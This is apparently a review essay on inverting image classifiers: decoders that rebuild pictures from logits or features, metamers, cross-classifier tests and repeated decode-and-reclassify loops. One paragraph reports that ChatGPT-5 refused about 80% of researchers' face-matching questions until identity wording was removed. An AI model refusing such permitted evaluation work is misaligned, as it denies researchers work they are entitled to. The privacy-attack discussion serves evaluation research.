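Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied nearly the same situation in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, requiring only that the class stay the same. In one example, they gradually turned a handwritten 3 into an 8, and a classifier with 98.64% accuracy still labelled it a 3. Robust training targets the reverse kind of attack.

They explain the effect with missing features. Suppose telling two classes apart properly requires features 1 and 2, but in the training data, features 1 and 3 are enough. A classifier that uses 1 and 3 can reach 100% accuracy, yet feature 2 can be changed until the object belongs to the other class without changing the classifier's output. Jacobsen and colleagues similarly explain that the usual training loss rewards a classifier for getting the label right, but not for using everything in the image that bears on the class.

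These results seem to conflict with the 2021 experiment. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that logits contain only a small fraction of the information people use to tell classes apart. Teterwak and colleagues found rich detail in the logits and attributed earlier poor reconstructions to weaker decoders.

Both findings can be right because they concern different sets of images. Suppose nearly all photographs of fire engines show red ones. If "fire engine" has the highest logit, the original very likely contained a lot of red, and a decoder trained on photographs will make the engine red. But an image of a blue fire engine could have exactly the same logits. The decoder works well on ordinary photographs, while the images that Jacobsen and colleagues constructed combine logits and other content in ways that photographs rarely do. Good reconstructions of ordinary photographs therefore don't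 show that all images with the same logits look alike.

### Faces that convince a second classifier

Privacy research offers the most detailed measurements of how often a classifier accepts pictures that don't resemble their target. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face-recognition classifier tries to produce a picture of a person who appears in its training data. Researchers usually count the attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same people, recognises the picture as the target.

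Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that many of these successes are false. Write T for the attacked classifier, x for a real photograph of person y, and x̂ for the picture that the attack produces. A false success is then a picture for which

T(x̂) = T(x) = y, but o(x̂) ≠ o(x)

This is Tang and colleagues' condition. The second classifier, E, is meant to detect such pictures, but it may make the same mistake, in which case E(x̂) = y as well.

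To test this, Ho and colleagues collected pictures that an attack on a ResNet-18 had produced but that didn't show the intended person. A second classifier, InceptionV3, still classified 89.04% of them as the target. For comparison, the researchers assigned random targets to real photographs of strangers. InceptionV3 classified only 0.94% of these as their assigned target. When the second classifier was MaxViT, a more modern network, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%.

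The comparison probably exaggerates how much of this is due to quirks the classifiers share. An attack that narrowly fails may still give a face the target's hair, skin tone or jaw, and a random stranger usually has none of these. Photographs of lookalikes would be a fairer control. Even so, the test shows that a second classifier can accept most of the pictures that don't show the right person.

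Ho and colleagues then re-evaluated 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model that handles both images and text. They showed it each picture beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they matched. The table gives four of the results. The last two columns show how often the second classifier accepted the pictures that Gemini accepted and the pictures that Gemini rejected.

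| Target and attack | Accepted by second classifier | Accepted by Gemini | Classifier's rate when Gemini accepted | Classifier's rate when Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, attack on ResNet-18 | 91.39% | 28.37% | 94.58% | 90.09% |
| Faces, image generator trained on art portraits | 72.50% | 1.56% | 90.91% | 72.21% |
| Dog breeds | 81.98% | 74.58% | 89.11% | 61.07% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 66.00% | 45.00% | 76.11% | 57.73% |

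In the first row, the classifier accepted 95% of the good pictures and 90% of the bad ones, so acceptance is almost no evidence that a picture is good. If Gemini is correct, 28.4% of all the pictures show the right person. Among the pictures the classifier accepted, the share is only 0.2837 × 0.9458 / 0.9139, or 29.4%.

### How good is the multimodal judge?

Gemini makes mistakes too. On real photographs from the same face collection, it accepted 93.84% of pairs that showed the same person and 4.41% of pairs that showed different people. It was less reliable on the attack pictures. Ho and colleagues asked four people to label each of 300 pictures and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 22.88% of the pictures that people had rejected and rejected 4.84% of those they had accepted.

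These errors would make the attack on ResNet-18 look better than it was. If the same error rates applied there and p was the true share of good pictures, then

0.2837 = 0.9516p + 0.2288(1 − p)

which gives p = 7.6%. Ho and colleagues also report a lower false-acceptance rate for Gemini, 15.13%, again with people's judgements as the standard. That would put p at about 17%. Either way, the true share would be even further below the classifier's 91.39%.

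The same human comparison gives the second classifier a false-acceptance rate of 43.70%, which is much worse than Gemini's but about half the 90% in the first row of the table. The human labels cover several attacks, which may explain part of the difference. The labels for the 89.04% test also appear to come from Gemini, because most of the rates in an extended version of that test match those from the re-evaluation. The size of the problem for faces is therefore less certain than the percentages suggest.

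For dogs, the overall difference between Gemini and the classifier may not be real. On real photographs, Gemini rejected 9.92% of matching pairs and accepted 1.25% of non-matching ones. Correcting its 74.58% acceptance rate for these errors gives 82.6%, almost the same as the classifier's 81.98%. The two would still disagree about individual pictures, but there would be no evidence that the classifier accepts too many overall. Matching a breed is also easier than matching a person, because any dog of that breed will do.

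The results also depend on the wording of the question and the model used. Three wordings of the question gave an average acceptance rate of 29.19%, with a standard deviation of 3.21 points. ChatGPT-5 at first refused about 80% of the questions about matching faces. When Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, it refused only 2% and was about as accurate as Gemini on real photographs.

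### Does this apply to a learned decoder?

The attacks search directly for pictures with a high class score. They adjust the input w of an image generator G to minimise

−log P_T(y | G(w)) + λL(w)

The first term is small when the attacked classifier gives person y a high probability. The second, with weight λ, penalises unnatural pictures. Neither term compares the result with a photograph of y, so the search benefits from any quirk that raises the probability, whether or not it makes the face more like y's.

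A learned decoder isn't always under this pressure. Teterwak et al. and Neukirch et al. both trained their decoders without passing reconstructions back through the classifier. Training therefore couldn't use the classifier's gradients to produce images that happen to fool it, so the false-acceptance rates for faces shouldn't be applied to these decoders.

Some inversion methods fall in between. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search uses the classifier's gradients, but to match a whole set of features rather than a single class. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their 2016 decoder with a loss based on a network's features. A decoder trained to make the classifier output a given label would have nearly the same objective as an attack. Before interpreting a high agreement rate, it is worth checking whether the classifier that assigns the final class was also used to train the decoder.

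Even without this pressure, a decoder can behave much like the stored-picture example. If it learns to draw a typical tabby whenever the tabby logit is high, it may score well without reproducing the particular cat in the original image.

### Following the picture through the network

A classifier can process two images differently and still assign them the same class, so comparing their activations at earlier layers may reveal differences that the final classification does not show. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) developed such a check for feature visualisations, which are images made to activate one part of a network as strongly as possible.

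They used Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier, and made an image for each class. At every layer, they calculated how similar its activations were to those of real photographs of that class. They then put the result on a scale with two reference points:

score = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s is the average similarity between the generated image and real photographs of its class, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and s_different is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the network processes the image like an ordinary member of the class, and a score of 0 means the image is no closer to that class than to any other.

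Through the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity scores were around 0, meaning that the activations for a made-up "cat" resembled those for real cats no more than those for pizzas or aeroplanes. The scores rose only in the last third. The images activated the right class at the end, but Geirhos and colleagues concluded that they don't explain how the network recognises real photographs.

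They also showed that a network can, in principle, process natural and synthetic images completely differently. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguished the two with 99.49% accuracy and sent the signal down a different route for each. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, but its feature visualisations showed whatever the researchers chose.

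The check could be adapted to the round trip by comparing each reconstruction with its own original. A score of 1 would then be weak evidence of resemblance, because another photograph of the same class would score 1 on average. The stored-picture decoder would also score about 1 when the original was correctly classified. A faithful reconstruction should score well above 1, at least in the middle and later layers. Metamers should score lower, because their activations generally differ from the original's in layers before the matched one.

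The results would need careful interpretation because a good reconstruction from logits may show the object in another position, which would greatly change the early activations. Geirhos and colleagues likewise accept differences in low-level features and are more concerned about the layers that respond to parts of objects. They describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, since later activations can be similar even when the network processed the image differently in earlier layers.

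### Agreement across classifiers

If a reconstruction keeps its class only because of a quirk in one network, other networks should usually disagree, and with metamers they do. The 2023 metamer study found that other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found the same sharp decline in recognition with every network it used for evaluation. Metamers from robust classifiers were easier for both other networks and people to recognise.

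Matching the activations of several networks can also make reconstructions more recognisable and natural. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* adjusted one image to match the activations of four convolutional networks in turn, taking ten steps for each and repeating the cycle thousands of times. A single network's late-layer metamers were unrecognisable, but the group's were recognisable and looked natural. Metamers from a group of robust vision transformers also looked natural, but classifiers often failed to give them the original's class, so a natural appearance does not show that a reconstruction has kept its class.

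Neukirch and colleagues tested learned inversions this way, passing the reconstructions from each of their three classifiers through all three. The table shows the top-1 match.

| Features taken from | Judged by ResNet-50 | Judged by ConvNeXt | Judged by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

If the reconstructions depended on quirks of the network that supplied the features, each classifier should do best on its own reconstructions. Only SwinV2 does, by 1 point, and ResNet-50 does worst on its own. For a given set of reconstructions, changing the classifier shifts the rate by 4 to 8 points, while for a given classifier, changing the source of the features shifts it by 14 to 19. This is good evidence that the reconstructions contain features of the class that all three networks can use, and that they are unlike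 the metamers of a standard ResNet-50.

But the three classifiers and the decoder were all trained on ImageNet, so the classifiers' results are not independent. Suppose that ImageNet's photographs of a certain fish usually show someone holding it. All three classifiers could learn to rely on the hands, and the decoder could learn to draw hands whenever the features suggest that fish. The classifiers would then all assign the fish's class to a picture with convincing hands and an unrecognisable fish. They also learned from the same incorrect labels.

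Extra judges help less the more their mistakes overlap. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad pictures. If their mistakes are independent, all three would accept only 0.1% of bad pictures. If they always make the same mistakes, all three would accept 10%, and the second and third judges would add nothing.

Ho and colleagues' results suggest how strong this effect can be. In one set of tests, the second classifier accepted 84.69% of the pictures from an attack on a ResNet-101, and Gemini accepted 28.68%. The researchers then attacked a version in which only the later layers had been trained on the faces, with the early layers kept unchanged from training on other data. The pictures were only slightly worse at showing the right person, with Gemini's rate falling to 25.09%, but the second classifier's rate fell to 34.17%. The researchers attribute this larger drop to the smaller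 overlap between the features of the two networks.

A judge with different training data, such as the CLIP model Perera and colleagues used, is therefore more informative. People or multimodal models could also judge the reconstructions, although a multimodal model may also have learned from ImageNet or similar pictures. Another option is a network trained on separate photographs with separately collected labels.

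If asked only for the class, none of these judges would catch the stored-picture decoder when the original was classified correctly, because they would all agree that a stored photograph of a tabby shows a tabby. They might object if the original was a lynx misclassified as a tabby.

Detecting the stored-picture decoder requires a test of whether a reconstruction can be matched to its particular original. For example, a judge could compare a reconstruction with ten photographs that the classifier had assigned to the same class, including the original, and try to pick the original. With the stored-picture decoder, the judge would do no better than chance, 10%, whatever the decoder's agreement rate. Bordes and colleagues' ranking is a similar test without a human judge. It tests whether the original is the closest photograph to its reconstruction in feature space. Researchers could run either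 test separately on correctly classified and misclassified originals.

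## What does a failed round trip show?

A failed round trip shows that decoding and reclassifying the image lost the original class, but not that the classifier had discarded the information behind its first answer. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, so a decoder that receives the logits also receives the class. In the 2021 experiment, the robust classifier gave a different class to 46% of the reconstructions of correctly classified images, even though the decoder's input always contained the original class.

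A perfect score is always possible, since a decoder could get one by storing one photograph per class. A failure must therefore come either from the decoder, which didn't turn the logits into a suitable picture, or from the classifier's response to that picture.

### How a decoder can have the class and lose it

Suppose two photographs have the same logits except that one has 5.6 for tabby cat and 5.5 for lynx, and the other has 5.5 for tabby cat and 5.6 for lynx. A decoder will probably draw almost the same picture from both, and the classifier will probably give both pictures the same class, in which case one of the two round trips fails. To pass both, the decoder would have to reproduce the difference between the two logits to within 0.1. Teterwak and colleagues' training gave no special weight to that difference.

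It is possible to build a classifier that has an exact round trip. In the one that Ehrlich and colleagues designed, each block of the network splits its values into a part that it keeps, x₀, and a part that it drops, x₁, and computes

y = x₀ · s(x₁) + t(x₁)

where s and t are small networks and s is always positive. To go backwards, another network guesses the dropped part from y, and the program solves the equation for x₀. Take s(x₁) = 1 + x₁² and t(x₁) = x₁. The inputs x₀ = 4 and x₁ = 1 give y = 9. If the guess for x₁ is 0, then x₀ has to be 9, and the pair (9, 0) gives y = 9 again. The guess was wrong but the output is exactly right, and this works for any guess.

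The ImageNet version reduces 196,608 pixel values to 1,000 logits. Its built-in inverse would still have an agreement rate of 100%, as long as the pixel values aren't rounded or clipped. So a classifier can discard nearly everything about an image without lowering the highest possible agreement rate.

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, give a more general version of the point. Their decoder assigns a probability to every possible image x, given the features h. Write p(x|h) for the true probabilities and q(x|h) for the decoder's. The information about the image that such a decoder can demonstrate is

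I(x; h) − average KL(p(x|h) ‖ q(x|h))

where I(x; h) is the information that the features really contain. The KL term is never negative, so the result is a lower bound, and the shortfall is entirely the decoder's own error. Suppose an image is equally likely to be any of eight pictures, and the features narrow this down to two. They contain 2 bits of information. A poorly trained decoder that narrows it down only to four pictures, including the right two, demonstrates 1 bit. The other bit is still in the features.

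In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) define representation so that features represent something only relative to a readout, the procedure that extracts it. Picking the highest logit is one readout of the class, and drawing a picture and classifying it is another, much less reliable one. They used gradient search as the readout and added heavy noise to the features of VGG19, an older ImageNet classifier. In the early and middle layers, the search still recovered the photographs closely when the noisy features had a correlation of only 0.3 with the original ones. These layers evidently store the image with a lot of redundancy, so a failed reconstruction from them is especially weak evidence that information was lost.

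The argument covers only the class that the classifier itself predicted. If it misclassified a lynx as a tabby cat, its logits certainly contain "tabby cat", but they may have lost whatever identifies the lynx, so failing to recover the true class could reflect a real loss. The argument also requires the same classifier to encode the original image and classify the reconstruction. When Perera and colleagues use CLIP to classify reconstructions made from ConvNeXt's features, a change in CLIP's prediction may mean that ConvNeXt discarded information that CLIP uses.

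### The pooled-feature result

Neukirch and colleagues got low agreement rates from pooled features, such as 22% for ResNet-50, but these rates don't show that pooling destroys the class. ResNet-50 computes its logits from those same features, so they must contain the predicted class.

The other two classifiers also average their features before predicting. *ClaudesLens* (2024) describes how ConvNeXt averages its last feature map over all positions and predicts from the averages. *Relaxed Attention for Transformer Models* (2022) describes Swin's output stage, which SwinV2 shares, as a normalisation step, then averaging, then a single layer that produces the class scores. Because SwinV2 normalises before averaging, the argument requires features taken after normalisation. Neukirch and colleagues took theirs directly before the averaging (pooling) layer, which is consistent with this requirement.

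Their image generator could draw the classes, too. In their control run with class names alone, all three classifiers usually recognised the result.

| Classifier | Generator given the class name | Decoder given pooled features | Decoder given the feature map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68% | 22% | 63% |
| ConvNeXt | 71% | 18% | 76% |
| SwinV2 | 72% | 23% | 81% |

A very simple decoder could therefore have applied the classifier's own last layer to the pooled features and put the name of the predicted class in the prompt. That should keep the class about 70% of the time, three to four times as often as the trained decoder did.

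So the trained decoder must have failed to translate the features into something the generator could use. One likely reason is the ControlNet, which people normally use to steer a generator with a spatial layout such as a depth map. Here it received the same pooled values at every position, so it had no layout to use. Pooling discards the layout, so the conclusion that pooled features are too coarse for studying spatial structure still stands.

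A different decoder recovered much more from pooled features. Bordes and colleagues trained a whole diffusion model on ResNet-50's 2,048 pooled values, feeding them into every block, instead of attaching a ControlNet to a frozen generator. In their ranking test, 1/rank averaged 0.69 for the ordinary classifier, so the original came first for between 38% and 69% of the reconstructions. They didn't measure agreement, but features this close to the original's would usually give the same class.

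### Where failures come from

The decoder is the first thing to suspect when a round trip fails, because changing it while keeping the features fixed can move agreement by more than 50 points. Even a well-trained decoder can fail if it runs for too few steps. With only one step, Perera and colleagues' decoder produces roughly the blurry average of the possible images. On ConvNeXt's features, a separate model's score for finding the same objects in the reconstruction as in the original rose from 38.2% after one step to 63.5% after five, with the same features and trained networks.

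Gaps in the decoder's training data can also cause failures. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) warns that a decoder trained on a limited dataset may produce implausible images from features unlike those it was trained on. In either case, researchers can give the same logits to a stronger decoder. Any failures that disappear were caused by the first decoder. Those that remain don't prove that information was lost, because an even better decoder might fix them.

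The effect of low resolution is harder to isolate. The 2021 originals were already 64 pixels wide, the same as the reconstructions, so shrinking them would reveal nothing. But at that size, the features that separate two dog breeds may cover only a few pixels, and a small error in the reconstruction can remove them. Testing this would require a second decoder trained at a higher resolution.

Sometimes a reconstruction contains the original class but the classifier misses it, because the decoder leaves textures or edges that never occur in photographs. To check, researchers could retrain a copy of the classifier's last layer on reconstructions, using each original's predicted class as the label. If the retrained copy recognised the original class in new reconstructions much more often than the unmodified classifier did, the reconstructions contained class information that the unmodified classifier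 missed.

More natural images can fail the round trip more often. Ehrlich and colleagues compared their method on ImageNet with DPS, a diffusion method that uses a classifier's gradients to steer each image towards the target logits. DPS had higher top-5 agreement under an independent ConvNeXt (71.1% against 49%), but its images were much less natural, with an FID of 54.0 against 30.7. They attribute DPS's higher agreement to images that the classifier assigns to the target class although they don't depict it.

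The random detail that a decoder invents can also change the class, because an unlucky choice may tip a close decision. Making two reconstructions of each original with different random numbers would show how often this happens. Let A be the agreement rate and B the share of originals for which both reconstructions keep the class. Then

(B − A²) / (A − A²)

is the share of the variation that comes from differences between originals, with the rest coming from the random numbers. With A = 54%, B would be 54% if each original always passed or always failed, and 29% if every original had the same 54% chance each time. A value of 42% would mean that the two sources matter about equally.

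### Does the robust classifier's higher rate mean better-preserved features?

Teterwak and colleagues took the robust classifier's lead of about 5 points as a sign that its decoder is "better at preserving features used for classification". The lead may be chance, but even if it is real, the reason could be that the robust classifier is less affected by flaws in the reconstructions. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the robust classifier both supplied the logits and classified the reconstructions.

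Some evidence for better preservation doesn't depend on either classifier's second answer. The robust reconstructions were closer to the originals according to both human judgments and LPIPS. They also varied less than the standard classifier's reconstructions when Teterwak and colleagues kept the logits fixed and changed the decoder's random input. The changes were mostly in shape, pose, size and position. Animals often flipped from left to right, but pictures rarely turned upside down.

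Bordes and colleagues infer that the features contain what stays the same across such samples and not what varies. On that reading, robust logits determine more of the image, so the decoder has less to get wrong.

This is weaker support than it looks. Teterwak and colleagues judged the variation by eye and reported no measurements. Variation also depends on the decoder. In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, a decoder that always started from the predicted average produced a single fixed image for each set of features. Yet its images scored only 44.4% on the object test, against 65.9% for the full method. Visible variation can also be a poor guide to how much information was lost. Nash and colleagues found the largest drop in their information bound between a network's first two layers, but the samples became visibly more varied mainly in later layers.

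Classifiers learn to ignore pose and position, so a reconstruction can vary a lot in both without changing class. It would be more informative to count how often the class changes when only the random numbers change.

The rival explanation depends on whether robust training helps with flaws not designed to fool the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) distinguishes a classifier's worst-case performance under small changes designed to fool it from its average performance under common corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather. A decoder's flaws are more like corruptions, because they are large and not designed to fool the classifier.

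Findings are mixed on whether robust training helps classifiers handle corruptions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that vulnerability to adversarial examples and vulnerability to corruptions have the same underlying cause, so reducing one should usually reduce the other. That would favour the rival explanation. But *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary robust training can make ImageNet classifiers much worse at handling corruptions, especially fog and changes in contrast. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reviews earlier results in which robust training helped on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

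The ImageNet results are more relevant here, and they count against the rival explanation. If reconstructions tend to be pale, the robust classifier might even be the more easily disturbed of the two. Better-preserved features therefore seem the likelier explanation for any real lead. This is far from settled, because none of these studies tested Qin and colleagues' classifier on a decoder's output.

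### A crossed test

To separate the explanations, both classifiers should classify both sets of reconstructions. The test would use only originals that both classifiers get right, so that each image's original class is the same for both. It would also include copies of the originals degraded with blur, noise and lower contrast until their average LPIPS distance from the originals matched that of the reconstructions. These copies are made without either classifier's logits, so each classifier's accuracy on them would show how well it classifies degraded images in general.

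If the only difference is that robust logits give pictures with more of the relevant features, the results might look like this:

| Images | Robust classifier keeps the class | Standard classifier keeps the class |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed from robust logits | 54% | 54% |
| Reconstructed from standard logits | 49% | 49% |
| Degraded originals | 52% | 52% |

If the only difference is that the robust classifier copes better with flaws, they might look like this:

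| Images | Robust classifier keeps the class | Standard classifier keeps the class |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed from robust logits | 54% | 49% |
| Reconstructed from standard logits | 54% | 49% |
| Degraded originals | 54% | 49% |

Both tables show 54% for the robust classifier and 49% for the standard classifier, each on its own reconstructions. Those are roughly the only two figures the 2021 experiment measured.

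Write A(s, c) for the agreement rate when the logits come from classifier s and classifier c classifies the reconstruction, with R for robust and S for standard. Then

source effect = ½[A(R,R) − A(S,R) + A(R,S) − A(S,S)]

classifier effect = ½[A(R,R) − A(R,S) + A(S,R) − A(S,S)]

The two effects add up to the published difference, A(R,R) − A(S,S). A lead of 5 points could therefore combine a source effect of 12 points with a classifier effect of −7. In that case, the robust classifier would assign the original class to 54% of its own reconstructions and 42% of the standard classifier's, while the standard classifier would do so for 61% of the robust classifier's reconstructions and 49% of its own. This could happen if robust training made the classifier worse at handling corruptions, as the 2020 study found.

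The robust decoder might also preserve features that only the robust classifier uses. The robust classifier could then score 54% on its own reconstructions while the other three combinations all scored 49%. If both classifiers did equally well on the degraded originals, the extra 5 points would have to come from something specific to the robust reconstructions.

Ehrlich and colleagues ran a crossed test of this kind on 6,000 faces, comparing their method with DPS. Their own classifier guided their method, and a ResNet guided DPS. Each score is the share of 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as eyeglasses, that matched the target, so random guessing would score 50%.

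| Images | Ehrlich and colleagues' classifier | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues' method | 92.5% | 88.7% |
| DPS | 73.8% | 92.2% |

Each method scored about 92% with its own classifier, so an ordinary round trip would have rated them equal. With the other method's classifier, DPS scored 15 points lower than its rival. An independent classifier showed almost the same gap, with 87.9% for the rival and 73.0% for DPS. Reducing the strength of DPS's guidance to a tenth lowered its score with the ResNet slightly, to 90.4%, but raised its score with the independent classifier to 83.7%. Evidently, the stronger guidance had been exploiting quirks of the ResNet.

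In Neukirch and colleagues' crossed comparison of three classifiers, the source of the features mattered more than the classifier that judged the images. None of the three was a robust classifier, however. For the 2021 pair, the decoders already exist. Reconstructions from the Inception-V3 decoder would be a useful addition to the degraded originals because they have the flaws of a real decoder but come from neither ResNet's logits. But Inception-V3 had standard training, so its pictures might suit the standard ResNet better. With 30,000 suitable originals from ImageNet's validation set, each rate would have a standard error of at most 0.3 points, small enough to tell these patterns apart.

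## What happens when the loop is repeated?

Teterwak and colleagues called their test "Iterative Stability", but their 54% and 35% agreement rates for the robust classifier come from a single pass. Further passes would show whether the classification keeps changing, settles on a new class or returns to the original. They can also expose errors too small to notice after one pass.

With Φ for the classifier and x₀ for the original, as before, and D for the decoder, the repeated loop is

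x_{k+1} = D(Φ(x_k))

so x₁ is the ordinary reconstruction, x₂ is the reconstruction of x₁, and so on. If the decoder also takes random numbers, they should stay the same throughout. With new ones on every pass, the image would keep changing even if its class never did.

### A stable image, a stable class and a correct class

The image is stable if x_{k+1} at least approximately equals x_k. The class is stable if the classifier gives x_{k+1} and x_k the same label, and correct if that label is the true class of the original photograph.

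If the image stops changing from pass to pass, its class stops changing too, but that class can still be wrong. Suppose the classifier labels a lynx as a tabby cat, the first reconstruction comes out as a fox, and every later pass returns the same fox. "Fox" is neither the original prediction nor the true class, yet comparing each pass only with the one before would give 100% agreement from the second pass on. A repeated test therefore also has to compare each pass with the original classification.

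### Twenty passes through AlexNet

In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox computed an image's features with AlexNet, decoded them into a picture, and repeated the process on each new picture for up to 20 passes. They did this separately for four layers, from the last convolutional layer to the class scores. They reported that several passes "do not significantly change the reconstruction" and took this as a sign that the pictures preserve important perceptual features.

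The result depended on the decoder's training. With a decoder trained on pixel error alone, the pictures quickly diverged from the original. This fits the one-pass measurements, in which that decoder preserved the features much less well than the one trained on all three losses. Even the better decoder had a feature error of 48% at layer FC6, which is large for a loop that looks so stable. Most of the error may arise in the first pass, which replaces a photograph with the kind of picture the decoder tends to produce and so leaves later passes less to change.

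The evidence consists of printed pictures, with no count of how often AlexNet's class changed. The label could have switched between two nearly tied classes without any visible change in the pictures.

### Why one pass doesn't predict five

A 54% agreement rate after one pass can be followed by very different results after five. The table shows the share of images that have kept their original class on every pass so far, under four invented assumptions.

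| Assumption | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pass independently keeps 54% | 54% | 29% | 4.6% |
| Half the images have a 90% chance of surviving each pass, and half have an 18% chance | 54% | 42% | 30% |
| Images that survive the first pass have a 95% chance on each later one | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Nothing changes after the first pass | 54% | 54% | 54% |

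In the second row, 78% of the images that survive the first pass also survive the second. The fragile images have dropped out, but no individual image has become more stable. Differences in margin could produce the same pattern, so a rising survival rate doesn't prove that the loop is converging.

Repeating the loop could also change the gap between correctly classified and misclassified images. If every pass kept 54% of the correctly classified images and 35% of the misclassified ones, 4.6% and 0.5% would remain after five passes. The gap between the two rates would shrink from 19 percentage points to 4, while their ratio would grow from about 1.5 to about 9.

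These figures leave out images that lose their original class and later regain it. A real test should therefore measure both the share of images whose class never changes and the share whose final class matches the original.

### Fixed points, attractors and idempotence

A loop on ordinary numbers behaves in much the same way. Take the map

g(x) = 0.5x + 2

Starting from 12, repeatedly applying g gives 8, 6, 5, 4.5 and so on, approaching 4. The number 4 is a fixed point because g(4) = 4. It is also an attractor, because the loop moves nearby numbers towards it. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction, which here includes every number.

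Suppose a classifier labels numbers above 5.5 as A and all others as B. The starting value, 12, is an A, and so are the results of the first two passes, 8 and 6. The class changes only on the third pass, which gives 5, although the values were moving toward B from the start.

A fixed point is not always an attractor. The map 2x − 4 also leaves 4 unchanged, but it turns 4.1 into 4.2, then 4.4, then 4.8. Its slope of 2 doubles each deviation from 4, whereas a slope of 0.5 halves it. For images, the equivalent of the slope is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how each output pixel responds to a small change in each input pixel. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) explain in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* that a fixed image is an attractor if every eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 in absolute value.

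A map is idempotent if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Rounding to the nearest whole number is idempotent, because 3.7 becomes 4 and then stays 4. The map g is not, because it takes 12 to 8 and then to 6. In *Idempotent Generative Network*, Shocher, Dravid and colleagues (2023) made idempotence a training goal for an image generator. The generator learns to turn noise into images and to leave real images unchanged.

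A decoder can make the loop idempotent without copying the original. If Φ(D(φ)) = φ for any features φ, the second pass starts from the same features as the first and draws the same picture:

D(Φ(D(Φ(x)))) = D(Φ(x))

The loop is idempotent with both the exact inverse that Ehrlich and colleagues built into their network and the decoder that stores one picture per class. With either of them, a misclassified original keeps its wrong class on every pass. A decoder that always outputs the same grey square also makes the loop idempotent, but it loses nearly every original class on the first pass.

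### How small errors add up

Much of the research on repeated passes concerns autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder, usually trained with it, rebuilds the image. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses an autoencoder, so editing a picture several times can mean encoding and decoding it several times. *REED-VAE* (Almog, Shamir and Fried, 2025) reports that this autoencoder produces significant artefacts after only 5 to 10 passes, even with no edits in between.

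Errors build up quickly when each pass shifts the image in the same direction. If each pass removed 10% of a picture's contrast, the first loss would be easy to miss, but only 12% of the contrast would remain after 20 passes.

Almog and colleagues retrained the decoder on chains of passes, gradually increasing the number per image from four to 20. Their training loss compared the last image with the first reconstruction instead of the original. It therefore rewarded the decoder for keeping the image stable after the first pass, even if that pass had changed it.

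In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) made the loop stable without retraining. After decoding, their method corrects the picture just enough for the modified encoder to return the same code, using directions in which images vary little. In a test on 179 images, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 12.5 decibels of PSNR between the 5th and 25th passes, while the modified version lost 0.6. The modified loop is idempotent in exact arithmetic, but saving the picture in 8-bit format after each pass rounds and clips the pixel values.

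Image compression has the same problem. *Your Codec, Your Generator* (2026) tested several learned compression methods. When the original versions recompressed their own output, none reproduced its first file. After a similar modification, four of the methods kept the first decoded image unchanged through 50 rounds, even with 8-bit storage.

These results don't transfer directly to a classifier's logits. An autoencoder's code is meant to preserve the image, so the first reconstruction is usually close and the main problem is slow drift over repeated passes. A decoder working from 1,000 logits has to fill in far more missing detail on the first pass.

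### What the endpoint reveals about the decoder

If very different starting images lead to the same endpoint, the endpoint can't contain much information about any of them. It must come mostly from the networks, so it can reveal part of the decoder's image prior.

In an extreme case, the prior is a set of memorised photographs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 500 ImageNet photographs until its error was almost zero, and all 500 became attractors. When they started the loop from damaged copies, it often restored the intact photograph, but sometimes it settled on a different training photograph with similar content. They also started it from 40,000 test photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no endpoints other than the training photographs.

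The same study shows that a single pass can be misleading. An autoencoder trained on 2,000 handwritten digits could return a new digit almost unchanged after one pass, but repeated passes ended at one of the training digits. An earlier paper, *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018), describes networks that turn arbitrary images into a training image in a single pass. A decoder trained on more than a million photographs is much less likely to memorise them all in this way.

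In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) trained 30 autoencoders on small-image datasets, with codes of 2 to 512 values, and found a range between memorising and generalising. With codes of up to 16 values, the endpoints tended to resemble training images, and the autoencoders reconstructed new images less well. Larger codes gave more varied endpoints and better reconstructions.

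When Fumero and colleagues started Stable Diffusion's autoencoder from noise, the endpoints were geometric patterns and textures with no recognisable objects. Combinations of these patterns still reproduced real photographs better than combinations of random patterns did, so the endpoints contained something the autoencoder had learned about images.

Fumero and colleagues note that their method can't be applied directly to a classifier, because a classifier has no decoder. They suggest training a decoder on the frozen network, as a learned inversion does. As a first test, they used the decoders that Zheng and colleagues had trained on two frozen image encoders, and ran 500 ImageNet photographs through 300 passes. The change in the picture from one pass to the next fell towards zero, while the change in the features levelled off after about 150 passes. This is the closest available experiment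 to a long run of the ImageNet test, but they tracked only the sizes of the features and of the changes, not the classes.

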